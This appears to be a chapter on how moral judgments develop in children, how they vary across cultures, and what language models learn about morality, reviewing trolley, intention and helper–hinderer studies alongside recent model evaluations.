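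When judging whichever story came first, older children condemned accidents much less than younger ones did (the correlation between age and condemnation was −0.40), but condemned failed attempts about as much. So children seem to learn to excuse Jack rather than to blame Cliff. For the second story, only condemnation of attempts changed with age. Cushman and colleagues trust the first answers more because no earlier story could have influenced them and because they match three earlier studies. This is reasonable, but the effect calls for caution because it depends so much on the order of two short stories.

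Even the youngest children paid some attention to intentions. Four-year-olds condemned accidents 59 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for deliberate harm in a pilot test. They also found the task difficult, and the researchers discarded 28 percent of their answers because the children had got the facts of the story wrong. In the pilot, most such mistakes came from children denying that a boy wanted to break a mirror when the story said he did.

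The most informative result comes from comparing the two questions. These are the answers that children gave to the first question about the first story:

| | Naughty | Should be punished |
|---|---|---|
| Accident (Jack) | 34% | 53% |
| Failed attempt (Cliff) | 77% | 56% |

Adults show a similar split. They judge two equally careless nannies equally wrong, but would punish one far more if the child in her care died. Cushman and colleagues explain this with two mental processes, one for judging who caused the harm and another for judging what the person had in mind. Four-year-olds did not answer the two questions differently. The gap between children's answers was 26 percentage points at age five and 46 at age eight, summing the differences for accidents and attempts.

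Intentions first affected what children called naughty and later limited whom they would punish. If children were only getting better at understanding other minds, or at keeping two facts in mind at once, the two judgments should have changed together. Cushman and colleagues conclude that the children's moral concepts themselves were changing.

That conclusion seems right, but it doesn't explain the change. A nativist can say that the concept of a wrong matures late, while an empiricist can point out that family life teaches this split. For example, a girl who knocks over a tin of paint hears that it was only an accident, and then has to help clean it up. If children learn from such episodes, those whose parents readily excuse accidents should make the shift earlier than others.

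The slow change is harder to reconcile with the idea that a ready-made grammar produces adult verdicts in preschoolers. It doesn't contradict the trolley results, because the switch and footbridge cases have the same outcome, so even a child who cares mainly about outcomes has to use something else to tell them apart. But the change continues until age eight, which leaves plenty of time in which experience could influence children's judgments.

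### Bad side effects that children call deliberate

Adults consider whether someone did something on purpose when deciding how bad it was. The philosopher Joshua Knobe found that they also do the reverse, and consider how bad it was when deciding whether it was done on purpose. In his story, the chairman of a company approves a profitable programme after hearing that it will also harm the environment, which he says he doesn't care about. People say he harmed the environment intentionally. If the programme will help the environment instead, and he cares just as little, they say he did not help it intentionally.

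Leslie and colleagues tried a simpler version on 122 children aged three to five. In it, someone does something for his own reasons, knowing but not caring that it will also make another person happy or upset. Four- and five-year-olds tended to say that he upset the other person on purpose but did not make the other person happy on purpose. Three-year-olds mostly said "on purpose" in both cases, 81 percent of the time overall.

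The researchers also asked whether the character cared about the other person's reaction. Only 27 percent of three-year-olds answered correctly, even with a second chance, compared with 65 percent of four-year-olds and 79 percent of five-year-olds. Among the older children, only those who answered correctly showed the adult pattern. Leslie and colleagues infer that children show the effect as soon as they can understand that someone does not care whether something happens.

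This is one of the better results for nativists, because children seem to show the moral pattern as soon as they have the concept it requires, without an obvious period of practice. However, the study compared different children at a single point in time. Children who understand "he doesn't care" may have heard more talk about other people's motives, and that talk could have taught them both the concept and the moral pattern.

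The result also complicates the story of how children might learn the means principle. Suppose a father scolds his daughter only for things she did "on purpose". If four-year-olds use that phrase for bad side effects too, at least when the person doesn't care about them, then the phrase covers more acts for her than the means principle does. She would have to learn the narrower distinction from which acts he actually scolds and excuses, because the phrase wouldn't separate harm used as a means from harm caused as a side effect. This supports the poverty of the stimulus argument only slightly, because the bystander in the switch case presumably does care about the person on the side track, and children may well judge him differently.

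### Helpers and hinderers

One experiment with infants became famous because infants can't have learned much from moral talk. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a character that tried and failed to climb a hill. One character, the helper, pushed it up, and another, the hinderer, pushed it down. When the infants could then reach for either the helper or the hinderer, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper.

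Many similar studies followed. In one, a puppet dropped a ball, and another puppet either returned it or took it away. Five-month-olds reached for the puppet that had returned the ball, and three-month-olds, who are too young to reach reliably, looked at it longer. Some other laboratories did not find the preference for helpers. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) lists four papers reporting such failures, in addition to one much larger attempt.

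The larger attempt was ManyBabies 4, part of a programme in which many laboratories run the same infant study. In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, a preregistered study, Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2025) tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories on five continents. After exclusions, the analysis covered 567 infants aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. In the social version, 49.34 percent chose the helper. In a control version, in which the characters pushed a lifeless object up or down the hill, 55.85 percent chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed significantly from 50 percent or from the other.

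In the original experiment, 26 of 28 infants (93 percent) chose the helper. If at least half of the 567 infants saw the social version, the margin of error on the new figure is about six percentage points, so a true rate much above 55 percent is unlikely for this procedure. An experiment with 16 infants is too small to distinguish a rate of 55 percent from chance.

Researchers often repeat a show until an infant's attention falls to a set level, which they call habituation and take as a sign that the infant has absorbed it. The study gives no good evidence that infants who habituated preferred helpers. The original report stated that these infants chose the helper, or the character that pushed the object up, more often than the other infants did, by 53.29 to 49.21 percent. The *Correction to “Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers”* (2025) explains that this statistical result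 applied only to the control version. Across both versions, habituation had no significant effect, and the study's conclusions stayed the same.

Lucca and colleagues allow that the preference may be weaker or develop later than people thought, or may not exist. Hamlin and her co-workers argue that one scenario can't settle the question. Woo and colleagues point to studies with puppets, people and animated shapes, and to scenes of comforting, protecting and fair sharing. They also say that estimates pooling the published studies, including the failures, still show a robust preference for prosocial characters. *The Study of Early Social Evaluation* also sets the failed replications against this wider literature.

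The variety of the studies is a good argument against attributing all their results to some quirk of the hill scene. The pooled estimates are less reassuring because any flaws in the individual studies affect them too. If small studies with a positive result were easier to publish, pooling them would exaggerate the preference. Registered studies avoid much of this problem. Woo and colleagues ran three of them online with 141 eleven-month-olds, using the ball scene. In the first, infants looked longer at consistent helpers than at consistent hinderers.

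The other two experiments found weaker evidence. When a puppet behaved one way four times and then the opposite way once, infants preferred the more helpful puppet in one planned analysis but not in others, and the change of behaviour did not seem to surprise them. When the inconsistent act came first, they showed no preference. Parents and siblings are rarely as consistent as puppets, so an ability that fails after one inconsistent act would not help an infant much in judging them.

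The method may also be part of the problem. According to the episode notes for *Moral kombat (with Kiley Hamlin)* (2026), from the podcast It's Innate, Hamlin has recently struggled to replicate classic findings in her laboratory, though not online. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), including Hamlin and Lucca, conclude in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* that some infant findings replicate well and others do not, and that larger samples alone can't overcome the limits of the methods. Infants may prefer helpers in their first year, but the evidence is mixed, and for now a theory of morality should not depend on that preference.

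Even if infants reliably prefer helpers, the preference could mean several things. A baby who reaches for the helper may think the hinderer did wrong, or may just like the helper better. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (2026) proposes that infants take helping as a sign that one individual cares about another, which would tell them about that relationship but not about whether the helper is good. Studies of children between 14 and 30 months do suggest a more general judgment. After seeing an individual help or hinder, children can change whether they expect that individual to share equally with newcomers. But by that age, they may have learned this from their parents.

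### Five-day-old babies

Newborns have had little opportunity to learn. Geraci, Surian and colleagues, including Hamlin, tested 90 babies averaging five days old at a hospital in Catania (*Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, 2025). The babies sat in front of a screen with a different animation looping on each side, and the researchers timed how long the babies looked at each.

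In the first experiment, one grey ball approached another on one side of the screen and avoided it on the other. The second used a simple version of the hill, in which a ball helped a climber up or pushed it down. In the control versions, the ball being approached or helped was lifeless and never moved by itself, so the scenes were not social. The third experiment, which the team registered in advance, repeated the hill without the controls.

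| Experiment | Looking time, friendly scene | Looking time, unfriendly scene | Babies who looked longer at the friendly scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach or avoid | 44.5 s | 25.1 s | 14 of 18 |
| Approach or avoid, control | 30.6 s | 30.8 s | 8 of 18 |
| Help or hinder | 45.6 s | 30.1 s | 14 of 18 |
| Help or hinder, control | 31.6 s | 37.5 s | 6 of 18 |
| Help or hinder, repeated | 45.2 s | 28.2 s | 14 of 18 |

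These differences are large, and newborns can't have learned the preference from watching people help each other up hills. The controls also make it unlikely that newborns just prefer upward movement. In the first minute of the second experiment, those who watched the lifeless ball looked longer when it was going down.

All the babies, however, came from one hospital, and each group had only 18. The repeated experiment lacked its control because Geraci was moving to another university and lost access to newborns before the team could run the control. After the experience with the original hill study, a striking result from small groups needs independent replication.

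Geraci and colleagues think the result is evidence of an unlearned ability to tell friendly from unfriendly interactions, but leave open whether that ability is moral or merely social. Babies may prefer scenes in which two things move in harmony, which the visual system might detect without any concept of helping. In UBC Psychology's *Kindness counts*, Hamlin says that the result could reveal something very important about human nature, which is fair if read only as a possibility.

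If the finding holds up, it is better evidence for innate drives than for innate rules. Turner argued that genes can build crude detectors for things the senses pick up, and a detector for balls that move together would be very crude. It could draw a baby's attention to friendly encounters thousands of times before she understands any of them, giving her more chances to learn what helping is. The experiment's result can be explained without assuming that she has a concept of permission or obligation.

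### What each account predicts about age and experience

A five-year-old who judges trolley stories like an adult has had years to learn. If she heard only ten corrections a day from her first birthday, she would have heard about 14,600 by her fifth. By the size principle, a few well-chosen corrections could be enough to teach her a narrow rule. So early judgment doesn't by itself show that a rule is innate, and late judgment doesn't show that it was learned, since a nativist can say that the rule matures slowly. Either observation is informative only if nativists and their opponents have predicted beforehand when the judgment should appear.

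| | Age | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Moral grammar | Distinctions appear once children grasp the concepts involved, in much the same order everywhere | Differences in moral talk matter little, apart from setting any parameters |
| Statistical learning | Simple, narrow rules come first, and exceptions follow as children meet cases of them | Children of the same age judge differently if adults have corrected them differently |
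| Innate drives | Preferences and aversions come early, and rules later | Children share the aversions, but their communities decide which become rules |

The existing results fit the last two rows somewhat better than the first. Contact matters to preschoolers, children learn to excuse accidents only gradually, and the best evidence from newborns concerns what they like to look at. The main results that favor the first row are the side-effect finding and the trolley studies from Rutgers. None of these studies measured what the children had heard at home, so they provide evidence about the age column but hardly any about the experience column.

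The evidence from children supports giving a value learner some concepts early. Most four-year-olds can already tell wanting from causing, and children start to treat bad side effects differently from good ones only once they understand what it means not to care. A system without those concepts would have trouble learning from the scoldings children receive. The evidence gives much less reason to supply moral verdicts as well, because children's verdicts keep changing for years after they have the concepts.

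A more direct test would compare children of the same age who have had different experiences. Researchers could record how often parents excuse accidents and side effects, then test whether the children of more lenient parents draw the means distinction more sharply than the children of stricter ones. They could also study deaf children whose hearing parents have not learned to sign, who see much of the same conduct as other children but receive far less talk about it. If these children drew the same distinctions at the same ages, verbal instruction would be an unlikely source.

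## How far moral judgments agree across cultures

Children in different societies hear different corrections, so comparing cultures is a rough way to test how much experience matters. If people with very different upbringings draw the same moral distinctions, the distinctions may be innate, but there are other possible explanations. People may face the same problems and find the same solutions, as potters in many unconnected places did when they made hollow bowls. People also get ideas from each other, which is why most of the world now writes numbers with the same ten digits.

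Agreement across cultures supports the view that a moral rule is innate only if that agreement would be less likely otherwise. If an innate rule would appear in 95 percent of societies and a merely useful one in 80 percent, each society that has the rule favours innateness by only about 1.2 to 1, and societies that copied it from each other shouldn't count separately. A society without the rule favours the other explanation by 4 to 1. Such a society is weaker evidence against weaker forms of nativism, such as the principles-and-parameters and innate biases models, in which culture can adjust what is innate, but for the same reason agreement is weaker evidence for them.

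### The order of the trolley cases

The Moral Sense Test website ran an early large survey in 2003 and 2004. Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, analysed answers from about 5,000 visitors in 120 countries. 89 percent of respondents to the survey's version of the switch case thought the sacrifice was permissible, compared with 11 percent for the footbridge case. The researchers compared groups by nationality, religion, age, education and other characteristics, and found a gap between the two cases in every group large enough to test.

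The sample was less varied than the number of countries suggests. Everyone answered in English, and of the 2,646 people in this comparison, 2,218 were American and 24 were from India. The survey also included the stories of Ned, who would use the man as a means, and Oscar, who would kill him only as a side effect. Ned's act seemed permissible to 56 percent and Oscar's to 72 percent. Too few people from outside the United States answered these two stories to compare nations. The survey is good evidence that Americans of different ages and religions respond to the means principle, but not that people in other countries do.

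Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) used a much more varied sample in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*. They added the trolley cases to Moral Machine, a popular website about the ethics of self-driving cars, and collected answers from 70,000 people in ten languages. Each person judged the switch case, the footbridge case and a loop case, in which the one man's body stops the boxcar, much as in Ned's story. On average across countries, 81 percent would sacrifice the one man in the switch case, 72 percent in the loop case and 51 percent in the footbridge case. The order was the same in all 42 countries.

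Physical force has a similarly wide effect. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs et al., 2022) collected data from 27,502 people in 45 countries and found that people in Western, Eastern and Southern countries judged sacrificing one person to save others more harshly if the agent used his own strength on the victim. In Western countries, force mattered more when the victim's death was the means of saving the others. Elsewhere, the evidence for this combined effect was inconclusive and depended on which participants the researchers excluded.

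Awad and colleagues think that basic features of the mind explain the shared order better than cultural norms do. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that they offer no evidence for this. The objection seems fair, because the study's participants had a lot in common. All had internet access and chose to visit the site. Among the roughly 20,000 who described themselves, 75 percent were men, 75 percent were under 32 and 73 percent had been to college. Young graduates in Brazil and South Korea may have seen the same films and met the same philosophical puzzles, so the 42 countries are not independent tests.

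### Why a shared order leaves so much open

Countries that agree on the order of the cases can still disagree about what to do. A simple model separates the two:

odds of approval = b × m × c

Here b is the odds that someone approves of the sacrifice in the switch case. These odds are multiplied by m when the victim is used as a means, and by c when the agent pushes him. The averages from the 42 countries give b = 4.3, m = 0.6 and c = 0.4. A shared order requires only that m and c are both below 1. In a hypothetical country with the same m and c but b = 1.5, 60 percent would approve in the switch case, 47 percent in the loop case and 26 percent in the footbridge case. Most people there would reject the sacrifice in the loop case, although most people in the average country accept it.

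Awad and colleagues found much less support for sacrificing one person to save several in China and Japan than in the United States, with large differences within Asia too. Approval was higher in countries with more relational mobility, which is how easily people can form new relationships and leave old ones. The correlation was 0.67 for the switch case and 0.64 for the footbridge case. Awad and colleagues suggest that endorsing a sacrifice makes a person seem less trustworthy, and that this matters more where people can't easily replace their friends. If so, some of the difference between countries may reflect what people feel safe saying. Awad and colleagues think the pressure could also change what people believe, and it is hard to distinguish the two with a survey.

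A shared order in group averages can also hide disagreement between individuals. If nine people in a hundred approve in the switch case but not the loop case, and the rest treat the two alike, the averages will differ by nine points. When Hauser and colleagues gave people both Ned's and Oscar's stories in one session, only 5.8 percent judged them differently, perhaps because the others wanted to seem consistent. The researchers later contacted people who had judged only one of the stories and whose answer fitted the means principle. After an average gap of 20 weeks, a third of the 207 who replied judged the other story differently. The principle clearly influences some people in many countries, but the evidence doesn't show that most people in any country follow it consistently.

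### Communities that online surveys miss

Few people in small farming or foraging communities take part in internet surveys. In 2010, Linda Abarbanell and Marc Hauser published a study of a rural Tseltal Maya community in Mexico. Participants judged harm by contact and as a means to be worse than harm as a side effect, but they did not judge harmful acts to be worse than harmful omissions. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, Abarbanell and Hauser thought this was probably because of the community's close relationships and the obligations they create. People who depend on each other this much may think failing to prevent harm is as bad as causing it.

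In *Small-scale utilitarianism*, Winking and Koster (2021) also found no distinction between causing harm and allowing it, this time in a village of about 350 Mayangna and Miskito farmers in Nicaragua. In one story, a truck is about to hit five people. A bystander can save them by calling a man into its path, or by keeping quiet while the man walks into it on his own. On a scale from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good), villagers gave calling him an average of 3.58 and keeping quiet 3.51. Both averages are on the good side of the scale, whereas the Maya had rated the equivalent choices as equally bad.

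So the distinction between acts and omissions seems to vary more across cultures than the distinction between means and side effects. In the experiment by Cushman and colleagues, most people could explain the first distinction, but most could not explain the second. We would expect this pattern if people pass on the first by talking about it and acquire the second in some other way. But the cross-cultural evidence comes from only two communities, and the results from the village in Nicaragua only weakly support the means principle.

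In a first study there, 94 percent of villagers said they would divert the trolley and 78 percent said they would push the man. When Winking and Koster replaced the trolley with a cattle stampede, the figures were 94 and 62 percent. In a second study, which asked villagers to rate someone else's decision, pushing made little or no difference to the ratings. Answers in the first study were also rather unstable, since among people who took part in two rounds, the share who would not act rose from 8.5 to 27.7 percent.

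| | Who answered | Question | Switch case | Footbridge case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hauser and colleagues | Website visitors, mostly American | Is it permissible? | 89% | 11% |
| Awad and colleagues | Website visitors in 42 countries | What should he do? | 81% | 51% |
| Winking and Koster, first study | Villagers in Nicaragua | Would you do it? | 94% | 78% |

Pushing the man cuts the odds of approval to about a quarter in the second and third rows, but to about a sixty-fifth in the first. The surveys used different questions and samples, and approval of such sacrifices has risen among younger people, so no single difference can account for the gap. A designer therefore couldn't copy even the strength of the effect from one survey.

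One villager reasoned that burying five people would be a lot of work for the community. Another said that the Mayangna are few, so five deaths are a lot, and a third worried about the children five dead men would leave behind. The Yali of Papua, in Indonesia, gave nearly the opposite answers and rarely chose to sacrifice one man for five. But Piotr Sorokowski and colleagues, who studied them, think the Yali mostly feared that the dead man's relatives would take revenge.

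The Yali may have expected more deaths to follow, so the disagreement may be about facts rather than values, as with the belief that a cow carries an ancestor's soul. A system that recorded only the verdicts might conclude instead that the Yali care more about the rights of the one man.

### How much intentions count

In Mikhail's model, people have to work out what an agent intended before they can judge him. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) tested how much intentions matter in ten societies on six continents. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or farmers. The other two were Los Angeles and the village of Storozhnitsa in Ukraine. The 322 participants heard stories in which a man hits someone, takes another person's bag, poisons a water supply or eats a forbidden food. In some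 versions he does it on purpose, and in others by accident.

Overall, a deliberate or motivated act had five times the odds of a judgment one step harsher on a five-point scale. The factor was 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning and 1.5 for the forbidden food. The effect of intention was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. It was not significant overall on the Fijian island of Yasawa or among the Himba of Namibia. Intention may still have had an effect in those two societies, because on average only about eight people in each society judged each version of a story. But the effect differed greatly between societies, even for something as serious as poisoning a well.

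Between the ages of four and eight, the children at the Boston museum learned to excuse accidents. People in Western societies are unusually willing to excuse accidents, so some of what those children learned may have been a local custom.

A culture seems to have many settings for how much intentions count, one for each kind of wrong, and a learner can't infer them all from one. In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, Barrett and Saxe (2021) argue against the idea that each culture has a single setting, which would be a good example of a moral parameter. In parts of Madagascar, people believe that incest brings failed crops and deaths whether or not the couple knew they were related. Yet the same people distinguish accidents from deliberate harm when someone breaks a neighbour's bucket or kills his chicken. Western societies also have offences for which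 intention hardly matters, such as speeding.

People who ignore intentions in some judgments can evidently still think about them. When experimenters prompted people on Yasawa to focus on a character's thoughts, their judgments changed more than North Americans' judgments did. How much weight people give to intentions by default may depend partly on what they hear as children. Barrett and Saxe describe research among the Ku Waru of Papua New Guinea, where parents and young children mention beliefs and desires much less often than North American families do. An empiricist would look for this sort of difference in experience, but nobody has yet shown that it causes the difference in moral judgment.

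Some excuses had much wider support. In all ten societies, people judged a blow far less harshly if the man was defending himself, or if he had to get past someone to put out a fire. Insanity and honest mistakes, however, were strong excuses in Los Angeles but no excuse at all on Yasawa. Nichols's theory has trouble explaining the exception for self-defence, so finding it in such different places somewhat supports the nativists. But every society has to let people protect themselves, so the exception may well be a shared solution to a shared problem. It also doesn't always protect the killer from revenge, since some customs of blood revenge let a dead man's family retaliate even if the killer acted in self-defence.

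### Cooperation as shared content

Agreement may be easier to find in what people value than in the details of how they judge. According to the theory of morality as cooperation, moral rules solve the problems of living together. In 2019 Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse tested this theory by searching ethnographic records from 60 societies for seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods and respecting other people's property. Where the records contained a moral view of such behaviour, it was almost always favourable, and most of the seven appeared in most of the societies.

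This is some of the best evidence for shared moral content, but it fits all the accounts of moral learning. Innate drives such as sympathy could produce the agreement, and so could general learning, because any group that punished people for returning favours would soon struggle to work together. The same reasoning may explain why societies agree about cooperation and differ about intentions. Barrett and Saxe point to models in which groups keep cooperating even though people respond only to visible acts, not the reasons for them. If cooperation can work with or without considering intentions, different societies can settle on different approaches.

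A learner given a list of seven good things would also still have most of its learning to do, because the list does not rank a brother's needs against the village's or specify what helping a brother involves. In the Nicaraguan village, a man whose cow had died of a snake bite had to pay his brother to help him bury it. Many people elsewhere share the villagers' belief in helping relatives but would find that cold.

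### What language models assume about other cultures

What a language model learns about a culture depends on what people have written about it, and much of the text in pretraining comes from Western countries. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) cites warnings that the dominance of English can overshadow other languages and cultures. A model trained on this text learns a prior about other people's values, which researchers can compare with what those people say themselves.

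*Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compares estimates from several versions of OpenAI's GPT models with survey answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries. The survey measured how much people care about compassion, equality, reward in proportion to merit, loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers asked the models to estimate how an average person in each country would answer, and repeated each question ten times. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the models overestimated how strongly people hold moral values in Western countries such as the United States and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

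Zewail and colleagues surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries in local languages, including Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and asked the models the same questions in those languages. The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations. The same pattern appeared with a questionnaire based on morality as cooperation, which covered 63 countries, so it doesn't depend on how the first survey divided morality into categories.

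These findings have limits. People who answer surveys online may be richer or better educated than their neighbours, although the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The GPT models in the study, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, are now several generations old, and newer ones may do better. The study also measured what the models assumed about other people, not how they would judge a case themselves. The cause could lie in the training text or in the later fine-tuning, in which people, often Western, rate the model's answers. Mohammad Atari, one of the researchers, suspects both.

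A bad prior does more harm when the system gives it more weight. Suppose a model's prior puts a user's rating of the importance of purity at 2.5 out of 5, but her true rating is 4. If the prior counts as 20 observations, five clear signs of her true rating will move the estimate only to (20 × 2.5 + 5 × 4)/25, or 2.8. If it counts as two observations, the same evidence moves the estimate to about 3.6. Developers can't always get balanced data about every culture, but they can try to give the prior less weight where data are sparse. The system also has to detect the evidence, and a user may never mention purity unless the system raises it.

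### What to fix and what to leave open

The evidence across cultures supports building moral concepts into a value learner more strongly than it supports building in how much weight to give each one. A value learner needs to represent intention, physical force, harm used as a means, self-defence, kinship and property, because people in many societies respond to them. It also needs to represent the distinction between acts and omissions, because many people draw it, although the two communities in Mexico and Nicaragua gave it no weight.

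For some of these concepts, a designer could also specify which way they affect a judgment. The designer could reasonably start the system with a high probability that pushing someone to his death is no better than diverting a trolley towards him, that self-defence makes a blow less wrong, and that returning a favour is good. In the model of the trolley cases, this means assigning a high probability to m and c being at most 1, while leaving open how far below 1 they are. The system should learn the value of b, how much accidents excuse, and which duties come first from the people it serves. It should learn these separately for different kinds of wrong, since a community that forgives someone for breaking a bucket may not forgive incest.

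Learning one community's values would not make a system acceptable everywhere. In one story from the study by Barrett and colleagues, a man hit a weak person because he sincerely believed that toughening people up was praiseworthy, although his community disagreed. That belief did not excuse him in any of the ten societies. People may be just as unforgiving towards a machine that follows another community's rules in theirs, even if it has learned those rules accurately.

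## What language models learn without built-in moral rules

A language model starts pretraining with random parameters and no built-in moral rules, so any moral distinction it later draws must come from its training, helped by any general biases in its design. Researchers can therefore use language models to test the most vulnerable step in the poverty of the stimulus argument, the claim that a learner with no bias specific to morality would fail to learn principles like the means principle.

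### A strong claim and a weak one

Nativists could be making the strong claim that a learner without innate moral rules could not learn the means principle from any amount of evidence, or the weak claim that it could not learn the principle from the evidence a child gets. A single model that learns the principle from any text at all refutes the strong claim. To refute the weak claim, a model has to learn it from roughly the evidence a child gets.

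Nativists need only the weak claim, because no child has unlimited evidence. The strong claim should matter more to a designer because, if it were true, no training set could replace hand-written rules. The weak claim hardly matters to a designer who can give a machine far more text than any child hears.

Linguists have had the same argument about grammar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models* explains that many researchers see language models as proof that a learner can get what competent speakers know from data alone. If they are right, the strongest nativist claims about language are hard to defend. But recent models train on tens of trillions of words and word fragments, hundreds of thousands of times as many as a child hears by the age of five, so their success is little evidence against the weaker claim that children need innate biases to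 learn language from the data they get.

Even the strong claim is refuted only if the model has no hidden bias towards the right answer. Engineers designed the networks behind language models to track links between distant words, which may make grammar easier for them to learn. This is less of a worry for morality, because it is hard to see how a design for linking distant words would favour the means principle over a rule against killing people with your bare hands.

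The argument about grammar concerns both what people say and what they know, and a model could produce the same sentences in a different way. Gabe Dupre, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, doubts that models learn the grammar in people's heads, because their training text also reflects the writers' beliefs, aims and circumstances. Moral text is at least as mixed, since it reflects what people think is wrong, what they want others to believe they think, and what makes a good story.

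### Means, side effects and force

In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked 25 people for a yes-or-no verdict on each of 62 moral stories from four psychology papers. In one story, a teenager is about to set off explosives by accident, and the only way to save a crowd is to drop a cinderblock on his head. Two experts labeled the features of each story, such as whether the harm was a means or a side effect and whether the agent used force on the victim. The researchers could then work out how much each feature changed people's and models' answers.

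None of the models clearly preferred harm as a side effect to harm as a means. Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 responded to physical force as people did. GPT-4 agreed with people most often, but only 41.9 percent of the time when each answer could count as yes, no or ambiguous. A program that always answered "ambiguous" would have scored 47 percent, because people were too divided over 29 of the stories for their answers to count as yes or no.

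The models could often recognise the features of a story that matter to people, but did not give them the same weight. When Nie and colleagues checked ten moral stories on which GPT-4 had disagreed with people, its explanations got the facts right in all ten. An earlier OpenAI model, after seeing a few examples, labelled the moral features of a story correctly 71 percent of the time.

The 62 stories differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one feature. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) instead uses scenarios written to a template. Each scenario has eight versions, which vary whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the agent causes it or fails to prevent it. In one scenario, an architect called Noor renovates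 a park, so the neighbourhood can't use it for a while.

GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and 100 people judged ten scenarios. People and both models rated harm as a means less permissible than harm as a side effect. They also rated avoidable harm less permissible than unavoidable harm. Whether the harm was avoidable affected people's ratings more than twice as much as whether it was a means or a side effect. Whether the agent acted or failed to act had no clear effect on the ratings of people or either model.

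This is fairly weak evidence against the strong claim. The stories about means contain explicit phrases such as "as a means to improve some of the park's facilities", and a model could learn that such phrases go with disapproval without learning the means principle. GPT-4 helped to write the stories but could not reliably distinguish means from side effects, so the researchers had to supervise that step. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 are also several generations old, so their failures are a poor guide to what newer models can do.

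### A strong preference for doing nothing

In some tests, models distinguish too sharply between acts and omissions. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, asked several models to advise on realistic dilemmas or to answer as a person would. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports that the models' answers to 22 dilemmas were more altruistic than those of 285 Americans when self-interest conflicted with the greater good. When a moral rule conflicted with the greater good, the models usually recommended doing nothing, and did so more often than people did.

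A second study with 490 people found the same preference for inaction, and also that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", even when rephrasing the question changed which choice "no" meant. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, both tendencies persisted in more naturalistic dilemmas, where people showed neither.

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built a larger test with two versions of each dilemma. In one pair, a deer is badly injured. In the first version, a friend will kill it to end its suffering if you ask him to. In the second, he is about to kill it, and you can stop him. Someone who thinks the deer should die would answer yes and then no, and someone who thinks it should live would answer no and then yes. Lee and colleagues count two noes as omission bias, because you do nothing both times, even though the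 deer lives in the first version and dies in the second.

They found this pattern in all eight models they tested, at rates from 6 to 55 percent. Within each family, it was less common in the larger model:

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 55% (12 billion parameters) | 30% (27 billion) |
| Llama 3.1 | 49% (8 billion) | 11% (70 billion) |
| Qwen 3.5 | 27% (9 billion) | 17% (27 billion) |

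The rates are higher than they would be for ordinary dilemmas because Lee and colleagues kept only the 218 scenarios on which AI personas representing different ethical theories disagreed. The average was 30 percent for those scenarios and 17 percent for a random sample of all the scenarios they had written. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, but it made the opposite mistake, choosing to intervene in both versions, 23 percent of the time.

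Answering "no" to both versions is not necessarily a mistake. A person who follows an act-based rule against killing animals would refuse to have the deer killed, but the rule would not require her to stop her friend. The models might have learned such a rule, or they might just tend to say "no", which means doing nothing in both versions. This tendency seems more likely to explain much of the effect. If the text taught an act-based rule, larger models should learn it at least as well as smaller ones. Prompts that told the models to consider moral principles before answering also reduced the pattern, which would be odd if the models were following a principle.

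Fine-tuning may contribute to the preference for inaction too. Nie and colleagues also noticed that models tended to take a passive stance, and suggested that the written principles some developers use in fine-tuning might be the reason. If so, the preference reflects a developer's caution and doesn't show what a model can learn from text.

### The same dilemma in different words

A model's verdict is poor evidence of a moral principle if it depends on how the researcher formats the question. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) repeats an earlier study that gave models dilemmas from Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars. In these dilemmas, a car's brakes fail and the model has to choose who survives.

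Llama 2's apparent preferences almost completely reversed when Oh and Demberg relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". The model had been choosing largely by label. In the original data, Case 1 favoured the old over the young about three times as often as the reverse, so a model that mostly picked Case 1 seemed to favour old people.

Oh and Demberg then balanced the options and gave four open models each dilemma in 16 wordings. Llama 2 never gave the same answer to all 16 wordings of a dilemma. Mistral 7B did so for 0.01 percent of the dilemmas, Llama 3 8B for 1.3 percent and Llama 3.1 70B for 12.6 percent.

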